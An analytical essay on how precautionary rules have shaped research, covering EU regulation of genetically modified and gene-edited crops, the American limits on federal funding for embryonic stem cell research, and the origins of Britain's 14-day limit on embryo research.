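Since 1990, whether European crop law covers a plant has depended mainly on the technique used to make it, whereas the NIH's 2026 draft would regulate an experiment by its hazard. A breeder who inserts a gene needs one permit to plant the crop outdoors and another to sell it, but one who exposes seeds to radiation and selects a useful mutant can grow it without special permission.

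### The path from laboratory to market

Lheureux and Menrad (2004) report in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* that a modified crop takes 8 to 12 years of research and development before it can be sold. The early work takes place in laboratories and greenhouses, under separate rules on contained use.

To plant a field trial, a developer must notify the authority of the country where the trial will take place. That country decides whether to allow the trial, and its authority sends a summary to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Directive 90/220 set up this procedure in 1990, and its replacement, Directive 2001/18, also required governments to consult the public. The trials test whether the inserted gene is stable, how the crop compares with other varieties and what risks it poses. Their results form the core of the safety file, so a crop normally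 cannot be sold without having been tested in the field.

The EU makes a single decision for all member states on whether a genetically modified crop can be sold. The developer submits a file covering the plant's DNA, composition, toxicity, allergens and, where relevant, environmental risks. The national authority passes it to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a scientific opinion. The Commission then proposes a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. Both approval and rejection need a qualified majority, which depends partly on each country's population. If neither side reaches that majority, the proposal goes to an appeal committee and then back to the Commission.

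Applications often stall at this vote. *When Law Governs Science* (Allmark, 2025), a student thesis that reviews the literature, cites research by Smart and colleagues, who found that the committee had reached a qualified majority on a modified organism only once and that governments tended to follow domestic opinion, whatever EFSA had advised.

Smart and colleagues also timed each step for applications between 1996 and 2015. On average, the national check took 263 days, EFSA's opinion 929 and the political stage 594. The whole process averaged 1,763 days, or nearly five years. EFSA's scientific review took longer than the political stage, but American agencies took almost as long to review a petition, 889 days, and the American system has no political stage.

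Smart and colleagues warn against comparing the American and European totals. The American total, 2,467 days, includes field trials, while most European applications are for importing a crop, not growing it. A similar mismatch may distort the industry figures on approval times that the OECD cites. The European average also leaves out applications that never reached a decision. In 2001 the seed company Pioneer applied for approval of 1507, an insect-resistant maize, for planting in Europe. In 2014, 19 governments opposed it, too few for a formal rejection, but the Commission did not approve it.

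The procedure is expensive as well as slow. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall, working for the industry association CropLife International, estimated that bringing a new trait to market cost $136 million on average. About $35 million of that went on regulatory work worldwide. In the EU, even a cross between two approved plants counts as a new organism and needs its own approval. American regulators do not require separate approval for such a cross if they have already found each trait safe.

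### The halt in approvals and the trade ruling

The EU last approved a crop for planting under the 1990 directive in October 1998. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had a stricter law on safety, labelling and traceability. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001. No law imposed the halt, but the first five countries had enough votes to block a qualified majority.

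The stricter directive took effect in October 2002, but uncertainty remained. Scott's *Dramatic reduction in GM crop trials* reports that in April 2003 the Commission formally notified 12 member states that they had missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the EU added rules on modified food and on tracing it through the supply chain.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in completing approvals, in breach of the agreement on health and food safety measures. It also ruled against bans that six member states had placed on crops the EU had already approved,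 because no adequate risk assessment supported the bans. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale.

The ruling had little effect on what European farmers could plant. Most later approvals were for imports, and by 2015 companies could sell 68 modified varieties in the EU as food or feed. Only one is approved for planting today, MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide. A potato with altered starch won approval in 2010, on an application from 1996. BASF stopped selling the potato two years later, when the company moved its plant science headquarters to the United States.

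### National bans and the 2018 judgment

Some governments banned MON 810 despite its EU approval. France did so in 2012, citing new evidence of risk that EFSA had already assessed and rejected. In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make such governments justify bans on safety grounds. Directive 2015/412 lets a member state ban the planting of an approved crop for other reasons, such as economic effects or landscape protection. While an application is pending, a government can ask to have its territory excluded without giving a reason.

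Most member states opted out. According to Allmark's summary of a 2019 analysis by Mampuys and Poort, the opt-outs made bans easier but did not make approvals faster. They could have broken the deadlock, since a government able to ban a crop at home had less reason to block it for everyone.

The next dispute concerned gene editing, which can change or delete a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. Gene editing spread quickly after Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described the CRISPR technique in 2012. The 2001 directive exempted older ways of causing mutations, such as radiation and chemicals, because of their long safety record. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and other groups argued in court that newer methods should not share the exemption.

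On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption from the rules on genetically modified organisms did not cover methods that had appeared, or mostly developed, since 2001. A plant with a single edited DNA letter therefore needed full approval, even though plants with many random mutations from radiation remained exempt. The judgment was also hard to enforce. Laboratory tests cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence, so an inspector may be unable to identify an undeclared import.

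### How far field trials fell

European field trials collapsed after 1998. Published estimates of the fall range from 76 to 87 per cent, mainly because they end in different years.

| Fall | Notifications in 1998 | Notifications in the end year |
|---|---|---|
| 76 per cent | 254 | 61 in 2001 |
| 87 per cent | 254 | 33 in 2002 (early estimate) |
| 78 per cent | 254 | 56 in 2002 (later count) |

Lheureux and Menrad stopped at 2001, the last year for which they had complete data. Mitchell's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), in *Nature Biotechnology*, included 2002 but used an estimate that turned out to be too low. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008) gives the later count, so 78 per cent is the best figure for the fall to 2002. The "around 80 per cent" in many news reports is probably the 76 per cent figure rounded up. Some reporters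 applied the 80 per cent figure to trials, but Times Higher Education applied it to research projects and gave 76 per cent for trial applications.

All these figures count notifications of trials rather than active trials. Trials lasted 2.6 years on average, so many that developers announced in 1998 were still running in 2000, and the number of active trials must have fallen later than the number of notifications. Developers also cancelled some trials after announcing them.

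Trials partly recovered and then fell again. Notifications reached 111 in 2007, but 31 came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, so notifications from the fifteen older members had risen only from 56 to about 80. *From Genetically Modified to Genome Edited Plants* reports that trials rose unevenly until 2009 and then declined. By 2022, according to Allmark, there were six applications. This second decline was at least as striking as the first, and it came after the halt in approvals had ended.

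The type of developer changed too. Large companies made about 65 per cent of notifications from 1991 to 2001. Their share was about 35 per cent in 2003 and almost 80 per cent by 2007. Over roughly the same period, the share from universities and public institutes fell from around half to 15 per cent. The Commission suggested that smaller organizations could not afford the paperwork and monitoring, or the losses when vandals destroyed a trial. It also acknowledged that genetic modification had become less interesting as science.

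Mitchell reports that in the survey behind the 2003 press reports, two-thirds of large companies said they had cancelled at least one project since 1998, compared with up to a quarter of universities and public institutes. The main reasons overall were the law, public opinion and the market, but public bodies tended to cite lack of money and doubts about whether the science would work. Mitchell infers that political hostility had influenced grants. This is possible, but scientists in most fields give the same reasons for dropping projects.

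### Separating the rules from public hostility

The halt that began in 1998 stopped approvals for sale but did not forbid field trials. The missing products are therefore its direct effect. Any trials that developers gave up because of the halt are a chilling effect, even if giving them up was a sensible business decision. It is hard to know how many trials would have disappeared anyway.

Genetically modified crops also faced public opposition at the time. In a 2002 EU opinion survey, just over half of respondents thought modified food was dangerous. According to the campaigning research group Corporate Watch, most large British supermarkets had stopped using modified animal feed for most of their meat and dairy products. Activists tore up crops, ending many trials early. Campaigners claimed credit for the decline in trial applications. GMWatch's *Rise and fall of GM crops in Europe* (2002)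 presented a graph of it as proof of "the success of anti-GM campaigning."

Lheureux and Menrad attributed the fall mainly to the moratorium, but they had no comparison group and also mentioned public rejection. Comparing countries gives some idea of how much national politics mattered, because the same EU directives applied to all of them. The table shows Lheureux and Menrad's counts for four countries alongside the Commission's later counts.

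| | 1991 to early 2002 | Late 2002 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| France | over 500 | 73 |
| Italy | 272 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 209 | 6 |
| Spain | 180 | 162 |

Trials almost vanished from Italy and Britain, while Spain had nearly as many in five years as in the previous ten. The Spanish figure is somewhat inflated because Spain requires a new notification every year. But Spain still had about 43 per cent of the EU total when the Commission multiplied the number of sites by the number of years. A rule common to all members cannot explain such differences, although governments applied it differently.

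Public opinion does not fully explain the differences between countries either. Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Finland were the only countries where a majority favored the technology, yet in the later period Ireland had one notification and Finland had two. Climate and farming also matter, since MON 810 resists an insect that does most of its damage in southern Europe.

American trials peaked at 1,141 in 2002, when European trials were at their lowest, so a worldwide loss of interest cannot explain the European collapse. The comparison is rough because the United States counts each year of a trial separately. Crops with improved quality, such as altered starch or oils, were becoming less common in American trials as well as European ones, however. Technical and commercial problems were evidently holding these crops back in both places, so the EU's rules deserve less of the blame for their decline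 in Europe.

Other evidence suggests that consumer resistance would have shrunk the market for modified products but not eliminated it. In *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (2004), Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux had French shoppers bid for food in an experimental auction. They found that 35 per cent would not buy modified products, 23 per cent did not care, and 42 per cent would buy them if they were cheap enough. Livestock farmers have also willingly bought modified feed. The EU imports more than 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soymeal a year, mostly modified, so a modified feed crop grown in Europe would probably have found buyers.

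Even where planting is legal, demand has been modest. The area planted with modified maize peaked at 148,013 hectares in 2013. Slovak and Czech farmers stopped growing it after 2016. According to Inf'OGM's *Europe*, a report by a French organization critical of the technology, the area fell by about a third between 2021 and 2022 in Spain and Portugal, the only two countries still growing it.

The evidence is mixed, and nobody has credibly estimated how much of the decline the rules caused. Their main effect was probably to keep products off the market, because a company could meet every scientific requirement and still wait years for a vote. National hostility had more influence than the rules on which countries kept their trials. The two reinforced each other, since governments voted with public opinion and companies avoided crops that governments were likely to block.

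### What continued in the laboratory

Laboratory research declined much less than field trials. In the 2003 survey, crops designed to produce medicines or other health products made up about 11 per cent of European laboratory projects but less than 1 per cent of field trials. Quality traits were about as common as farming traits in the laboratory, while farming traits made up 77 per cent of those in field trials. European scientists were still working on a wide range of plants, but much of that work did not reach field trials. Charpentier was working at a Swedish university when she and Doudna described CRISPR, although that discovery came from studying bacteria.

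Some early research suffered. Joyce Tait, who directed a research center on genomics at Edinburgh University, told Mitchell that the EU's funding program did little to encourage plant biotechnology because the Commission was reluctant to put such proposals before the European Parliament. She also thought early-stage work was beginning to move overseas.

Gene editing followed a similar pattern. Testbiotech's *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* (2025) counts about 60 trials of edited plants that EU countries have authorized since 2016, or about six a year across the entire EU. Most were of potatoes and maize. It is hard to say how many trials the 2018 judgment prevented, because developers had barely begun to test edited plants outdoors before it.

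Patent data are of limited help in judging whether the rules chilled research. The European Patent Office received 8,203 biotechnology applications in 2025, 43 per cent more than in 2015, but that count includes medicine, and about a third of the 2025 applications came from the United States. WIPO's figures on plant patents are more relevant, but the gap they show between Europe and the United States opened before the halt.

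### Estimates of the benefits forgone

In *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income*, Park and colleagues (2011) estimated what European farmers lost by not growing modified maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet that farmers elsewhere already had. They assumed that farmers would plant these varieties wherever they offered an agronomic benefit, and calculated that farm margins would rise by €443 million to €929 million a year. Even the higher figure is well under 1 per cent of the value of what EU farms produce. It is also a high estimate of what the rules cost, because farmers would have planted less if buyers had refused the harvest or demanded a discount.

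Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2004), in *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet*, asked whether the halt was justified for herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. They estimated that the halt cost €169 million a year in lost private benefits. They weighed this against possible irreversible environmental damage, such as the spread of genes to wild plants. A government that can wait should release such a crop only if the benefits exceed the irreversible costs by some margin, because waiting keeps both options open. By this reasoning, the halt was correct if the average household valued the irreversible damage at about one euro a year or more.

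Whether the halt was justified depends heavily on how much Europeans would pay to avoid the risk, which no market reveals. If they would pay a euro a year, the halt was justified, at least for sugar beet. But the case for waiting weakened as evidence of safety accumulated, partly through EU-funded studies, so a halt that was right in 1999 could have become wrong some years later.

Neither estimate includes crops that nobody developed. These could be the largest loss, since a company that expects no European market will not design a plant for European conditions, but any figure for them would be a guess.

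Critics reply that these estimates leave out what the rules protected. Labelling and separation let shoppers avoid modified food, a choice that 95 per cent of respondents in the 2002 survey wanted. This is a strong argument for labels but a weaker one for blocking approvals, since shoppers can only choose between products that are on sale. Critics also point out that many modified crops were designed for use with herbicides, and that relying on them can breed resistant weeds and lead farmers to spray more.

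Another argument is that the rules protected small plant breeders. European breeders have traditionally been free to develop new varieties from one another's, but a patent on a trait can stop them. By keeping most modified crops out of the fields, the approval system also kept many patented traits out of European seed. But it also shut small companies out of the technology. They ran few trials even before 2001, and Allmark cites a 2007 study by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues that found that often only multinationals could afford approval. The rules therefore probably helped small breeders who wanted to keep using conventional methods and hurt those who wanted to use the new ones.

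### Regulation (EU) 2026/1388

In June 2026 the EU adopted a law that will exempt some gene-edited plants from its rules on modified crops starting in July 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories and covers only those whose DNA comes entirely from their own species or others they can be crossed with. MON 810 and other crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law.

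Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. They may have up to 20 genetic changes per set of chromosomes, so species with many sets, like wheat, may have more in total. An edit may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA or delete any number, but no sequence that codes for a protein may have more than three edits. Breeders may also insert longer stretches from related plants, generally only if the insertion does not interrupt an existing gene.

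A category 1 plant is exempt from the rules on modified organisms once an authority has confirmed its status. For a field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to check the file, other countries and the Commission have 20 days to object, and the authority then has 10 working days to decide. If nobody objects, this takes about eleven weeks, whereas approvals under the old system took nearly five years on average. If somebody objects, the Commission decides after consulting EFSA, and the member states' vote is only advisory, so a deadlock cannot delay the decision.

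The same confirmation covers both trials and sale. This answers Zimny's (2023) warning, in *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques*, that easier market approval might achieve little if breeders still struggled to test their plants outdoors.

All other edited plants fall into category 2, as does any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. These plants still need a risk assessment, authorization and labelling, although regulators can ask for less evidence where the risk is lower. Member states may also continue to ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Category 1 seed must carry a label, but food made from it need not.

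Opponents of the change charged that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders" (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026). Patents remain in dispute. Developers must declare any patents on a category 1 plant and, if they own them, say whether they will license them on fair terms, but they do not have to agree to do so. The Commission must study how patents affect breeders and, if it finds serious barriers, propose further legislation where appropriate. By contrast, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU*, count the excluded traits among the reform's limits and point out that it does not cover edited farm animals or microorganisms.

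The correction was slow. In 2019 the member states asked the Commission to study the consequences of the 2018 judgment, and in 2021 it concluded that the existing law was unfit for many edited plants. It proposed a new law in 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on 3 December 2025. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, because the Commission first has to write the detailed rules. By then, edited plants will have spent almost ten years under the full approval system since the judgment, including seven after the Commission found it unfit for many of them. By comparison, the NIH began relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines after two and a half years.

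## The American funding limit on embryonic stem cells

The United States limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research from 9 August 2001 to 9 March 2009. Scientists could still do the excluded work if a company, a donor or a state government paid for it, whereas Britain's 14-day limit on growing embryos forbids some experiments regardless of who funds them. Economists have measured the effects of the American limit more carefully than those of the rules on recombinant DNA or genetically modified crops.

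### From Dickey-Wicker to the 2001 rule

James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can keep dividing in the laboratory for months or years, and the descendants of cells from one embryo are called a line. Most lines come from embryos left over from fertility treatment, and taking the cells destroys the embryo.

Geron, a biotechnology company, paid for Thomson's work because the government could not. Congress had attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the health department's budget in January 1996 and has kept it there since. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* explains that the amendment bars the department from paying for research that destroys embryos or for the creation of embryos for research. In 1999 the department's chief lawyer concluded that a stem cell is not an embryo, so the NIH could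 fund experiments on a stem cell line as long as someone else had paid to derive it. The NIH issued guidelines on that basis in August 2000 and invited applications. In April 2001 the new Bush administration postponed the first review meeting, and the NIH never made a grant under those guidelines.

President Bush's rule kept the distinction between deriving stem cell lines and using them, and added a cutoff date. Federal money could fund research on lines that existed by 9 August 2001, "where the life and death decision has already been made," but not on any later line. The NIH first listed 78 eligible lines, but many proved unavailable or unsuitable, leaving scientists with 21.

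Whether the rule was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. Federal money had never funded research on human embryonic stem cells, so the rule loosened past policy, and the first grants followed in 2002. But it was stricter than the guidelines of August 2000, which had no cutoff date. Scientists had planned for those guidelines, and most of them saw the rule as a loss.

The rule also differed from the others in its purpose. Asilomar's organizers feared an accident that might never happen, while Bush objected to the destruction of embryos, which was certain to happen. The dispute was over whether destroying them was wrong, which safety data could not settle. Bush said that taxpayers' money should not encourage the destruction of embryos "that have at least the potential for life." In 2004 the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, conceded in writing to members of Congress that more cell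 lines might well speed up some research, but said the president's position still rested on this belief. The rule is therefore precautionary only in a loose sense, but it is useful evidence of how scientists respond when a government withdraws money from part of a field.

Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick recount in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* that in 2006 and 2007 Congress passed bills to widen the funding, and Bush vetoed both. President Obama revoked the rule in March 2009. Under the NIH guidelines that followed in July, a line could qualify regardless of when it was derived, provided the embryo's donors had given proper consent. By January 2013 the NIH had approved 200 lines. Dickey-Wicker stayed in force, so scientists still needed non-federal money to derive a line.

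### The American shortfall

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the rule's effect through citations. Scientists who build on a discovery normally cite the paper that reported it, so citations to a field's founding papers roughly show where the follow-up work takes place. The economists took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a scientific review that the NIH had prepared for the Bush administration in 2001. They counted the papers that cited these 16 each year up to 2007, separating those with an American corresponding author from the rest.

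The study compared embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was also an American breakthrough of 1998 in cell biology, scientists rated it about as highly, and it had spread abroad at a similar rate before 2001. No government restricted it, and laboratories did not use both methods, so a frustrated stem cell researcher was unlikely to switch to it. The study used 51 founding papers on RNA interference.

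The estimate is a proportional difference-in-differences. Suppose American citations to the RNA interference papers fell from 100 to 80 for every 100 foreign citations because science was growing faster abroad. If the same figure for stem cells fell from 100 to 40, it would be half the 80 expected from the RNA interference trend, a shortfall of 50 per cent. The economists repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups: papers printed next to the founding papers in the same journals, and research on adult or animal stem cells.

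| American citations compared with | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighboring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

With RNA interference research as the benchmark, American citations were lowest relative to the expected level in 2003, at 40 per cent. They were at 67 per cent a year later and 79 per cent in 2007. The 2007 estimate is imprecise and statistically indistinguishable from a full recovery. The shortfall of 35 to 40 per cent in the paper's abstract is an average over both the decline and the recovery.

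The 25 leading American research universities account for much of the rebound. Their shortfall averaged about 33 per cent, compared with 46 per cent at other American institutions. It occurred in 2002 and 2003 and then almost disappeared, while the other institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Furman and colleagues conclude that well-connected scientists found other funding or partners in less restrictive countries.

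The fall in 2001 came too early to be mainly a response to the August announcement. A stem cell experiment took roughly six months to a year to reach print, so scientists had begun most of that year's papers before August. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the grant applications. The field had no federal grants to lose yet, so if they are right, the expectation of a restriction was enough to deter research. But the American figure had also been 36 per cent below the expected level in 1999 and 11 per cent below in 2000, before Bush took office. Those estimates are too noisy to show a trend or to support a strong conclusion about any single year.

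The comparison with other stem cell research raises a larger doubt. Furman and colleagues gave it little weight because scientists could easily move between human embryonic cells and other kinds. But if Americans had moved, their work on other kinds would have grown, and the shortfall would be larger when measured against that work than against RNA interference. It is smaller in every period, so American work on other stem cells must have lagged too. The uncertainty may have affected laboratories that used several kinds of cell, as many did. Or other countries might have gained on the United States even without the rule, because their governments were investing in stem cells of every kind. In that case, the comparison with RNA interference exaggerates the rule's effect. The study can support only a range for the shortfall in 2002 and 2003, from 36 to 59 per cent.

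These percentages also do not measure lost experiments. About 1,600 American papers cited the founding work between 2002 and 2007, but Owen-Smith and colleagues counted only 32 papers on human embryonic stem cells worldwide in 2003, so most of the citing papers must have been reviews or studies of something else. The percentages also measure how far the United States fell behind other countries, so if the rule pushed work abroad, they count that work twice, as an American loss and a foreign gain. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) separately examined whether work moved abroad in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*.

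Later data are consistent with a temporary loss. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found no decline over time in the American share of the field's papers, though it notes that the rule may have delayed some work after 2001. The steady share is evidence against the prediction, common in 2004, that the United States was losing its lead for good, but it doesn't prove that the rule was harmless, since the share might have risen without it.

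### Separate laboratories

The rule allowed private money to pay for work on newer lines, but no federal money could support that work. A biologist with a federal grant for approved lines who wanted to study a newer one had to set up a physically and organizationally separate laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service, this meant duplicating facilities with funds that could have paid for research. Several Harvard professors ran two laboratories for this reason.

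Few groups could afford to keep this work separate from their federally funded research. MIT Technology Review followed one team that had been relieved by Bush's announcement and expected to start within months. Four years later, it had still not begun a full research program. The magazine reported that, with a few exceptions, companies and charities had not made up for the missing federal money. All this work was lawful, so any research that laboratories gave up because of the cost of separation was a chilling effect in the strict sense.

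Furman and colleagues are more positive about private funding, estimating that it roughly matched federal funding in the years after 2001. Both accounts can be true, because federal funding was small and the large private gifts went to a handful of famous institutions. In 2005, human embryonic stem cell research received about $24 million of the roughly $550 million in federal funding for stem cells in general. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Even there, raising the money and building the separate facilities took several years, which fits the timing of the rebound at leading universities.

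Scientists who relied on federal money had to use old cell lines, made with the techniques of the 1990s, that were harder to grow and less genetically stable than newer ones. Most had been grown on mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them a poor basis for treating patients. According to LAist, Christopher Scott of Stanford and his colleagues examined 534 papers from 1999 to 2008 and found that one line, Thomson's H9, appeared in 83 per cent of them. The rule was only part of the reason, since researchers also like to stay with a line they know. Owen-Smith and colleagues found that research still relied on a few old lines after 2009, when scientists had many more to choose from.

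### Uncertainty after 2009

Lifting the rule also caused disruption. The NIH now applied stricter consent standards to old lines as well as new ones, so H9 was not eligible for federal funding at first. Its supporters had to find and translate consent forms that patients at an Israeli fertility clinic had signed more than a decade earlier, and the NIH did not approve the line until April 2010.

Owen-Smith and colleagues describe a young scientist who had used Californian money to study nerve cells grown from a Harvard stem cell line, HUES9. Obama's order delighted her because it seemed to open federal funding to her. In December 2009 the NIH restricted 27 Harvard lines, including hers, to research on type 1 diabetes, because the donors had consented to nothing else. She was considering leaving the field. The restriction was defensible, but she could hardly have foreseen it when she chose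 the line.

On 23 August 2010, federal judge Royce Lamberth blocked federal funding of the research. The plaintiffs included two scientists who worked on adult stem cells. They argued that research on a line includes the destruction of the embryo it came from, so Dickey-Wicker barred federal funding for both. The order was stricter than Bush's rule because it also covered the lines Bush had approved. The NIH told its own scientists to stop their experiments, which halted eight projects. University scientists could keep spending grants they had already received. An appeals court suspended the order after 17 days and later rejected the plaintiffs' argument, and in January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

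Aaron Levine, who studies public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, surveyed American stem cell scientists in November 2010 and published the results in *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 of 370 researchers (about 14 per cent) said they were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 (about 9 per cent) said they were moving away from it, and 44 (about 12 per cent) said that uncertainty about policy was impeding further work.

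By the time Levine surveyed stem cell scientists, the order had been suspended for two months and the NIH could make grants again. Delays at that point were therefore mostly chilling effects, caused by fear that the funding would stop again. *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011), a release from the journal's publisher, reports that respondents were more likely to call the continuing uncertainty a substantial problem than to say the same of the brief ban.

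It is hard to estimate from these counts how much research was lost. The sample included scientists who worked only with other kinds of cell, so the percentages probably understate the effect on those who used embryonic cells. On the other hand, scientists with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, and all the respondents had an interest in stable funding. Levine also asked about plans, and some scientists who planned to leave the field may have stayed.

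### State money

Several states tried to replace the federal money, partly to stop scientists and companies from leaving. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin all authorized funding for the research or its facilities. California created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, which paid for work on lines the NIH would not support, such as HUES9.

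State funding came too late to start the recovery in American citations, which began in 2004. New Jersey was the first state to pay out research grants, in December 2005, and as late as 2007 only a limited part of the money states had approved had reached laboratories. Private money and foreign partners are better explanations for the initial rise, although state grants may have helped to sustain it. Later, according to *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, state funding for stem cell research partly exceeded the NIH's.

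State grants also protected scientists from federal uncertainty. *Policy Uncertainty, Ethical Controversy and Emerging Technologies* (Levine, 2013) found that scientists in states that funded stem cell research were substantially less likely to say that federal uncertainty was affecting their plans. The difference was greatest among those who used human embryonic cells. State laws that declared the research legal or encouraged it without paying for it made no discernible difference. This is consistent with money being the problem, since the research was already legal in most states. But states with strong biology departments were also more likely to vote for funding, and scientists there may have had better access to private money.

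### Reprogrammed adult cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University made mouse skin cells behave like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 his group and another at the University of Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells. These cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, can be made without an embryo, and those made from a patient's own skin may be less likely to provoke rejection. Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine.

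Some opponents of embryo research thought this vindicated the funding limit, which they believed had pushed science toward a better method. Porter and van der Linde made the same argument about environmental standards, and Genentech's synthetic insulin gene is a precedent for it.

The case that the American rule caused the discovery of reprogrammed stem cells is weak. The first such cells came from Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan, which did not depend on the NIH for permission to use human embryos. They were also mouse cells, which Bush's rule did not cover. Yamanaka published the method in 2006, before Bush ordered federal support in June 2007 for ways of making such cells without harming embryos. Unease about destroying embryos may have drawn scientists in any country to reprogramming, but that unease was older than the American rule and would have existed without it.

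The discovery also depended on the research that the rule made harder. Yamanaka's group chose its candidate genes from those active in early mouse embryos. Owen-Smith and colleagues note that the human version relied on skills and procedures developed for human embryonic stem cells, and researchers needed those cells as a standard for testing the new ones. A rule that stopped embryonic work altogether might well have delayed the substitute.

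There is a better case that the rule sped up the adoption of reprogramming. One of the two groups that first reprogrammed human cells was American, and Owen-Smith and colleagues suggest that the method may have spread so fast partly because scientists wanted to work without restrictions. A laboratory that switched could do all its work in one place and apply for federal money. But many laboratories would have adopted the method anyway, because it is much easier to make a cell line that carries a particular disease from a patient's skin than to find a suitable embryo. The early versions also had drawbacks, since scientists delivered the genes with viruses that could cause cancer. Reprogrammed cells certainly displaced some work on embryonic stem cells, but nobody has measured how much of that was due to the rule.

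### The 2026 pause on new lines

In a notice issued on 23 January, the NIH (2026) tightened federal policy again by pausing its reviews of new embryonic stem cell lines for federal funding while it assesses whether scientists still need them. The 503 lines already on its list, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to diseases, remain eligible. Dickey-Wicker still bans using federal money to derive lines.

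The NIH justified the pause by citing a fall in demand. It had approved no new line since December 2023, and its spending on human embryonic stem cells had been roughly flat since 2019, while its spending on reprogrammed cells kept growing. The immediate loss is therefore likely to be much smaller than in 2001, when the cutoff left scientists with 21 usable lines. But low demand is a weak reason for a pause, because reviewing a few applications costs little.

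The agency took comments until 24 April. Randolph (2026), in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*, reports that a federation of American biology societies asked the agency to lift the pause. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which represents almost 5,000 scientists, clinicians and ethicists, made the same request. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, the society warned that the pause could disrupt clinical research on major neurological and metabolic diseases.

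In a letter published by Senator Grassley (2026), a group of Republican legislators urged the NIH to go further by permanently refusing new lines and closing the registry. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) lists Senator Roger Wicker, after whom the 1996 amendment is partly named, among the signatories. The NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since. If it closed the registry and stopped funding the approved lines, the policy would be stricter than Bush's, and scientists would again have to seek support from states and donors.

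## The 14-day limit on embryo research

Since 1990 it has been a crime in Britain to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, whether the research is publicly or privately funded. The limit applies sooner if the embryo develops a primitive streak, the groove that appears as its cells begin to form the three layers from which the organs grow. Offenders face up to ten years in prison. The limit is the same for every experiment, unlike the NIH's containment levels for recombinant DNA, and it has not changed in 36 years.

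### The Warnock report

An American panel proposed the limit first. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts that in 1979, a year after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born, an ethics board advising the US health department cautiously supported research on embryos up to 14 days old. Scientists still struggled to keep embryos alive outside the body, so two weeks seemed more than enough.

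In 1982 the British government set up an inquiry into IVF and embryo research under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. No rule could have satisfied everyone, since some people believed that an embryo has the moral status of a person from conception and others that it is only a collection of cells. The committee declined to say when a person begins and instead considered how embryos should be treated. It recommended allowing research only under licence and only up to the 14th day after fertilisation, according to the government's summary in Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

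*The 14-day rule for embryo research*, a 2025 briefing from Britain's independent Nuffield Council on Bioethics, identifies individuality and the ability to feel pain as two biological considerations behind the number. Until the primitive streak forms, at around day 15, an embryo can split into twins, so it is not yet one definite individual. On pain, the prize essay *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet* explains that nerve cells begin to develop at about day 17 and that the committee took off a few days to be safe. Warnock also wanted a rule that inspectors could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

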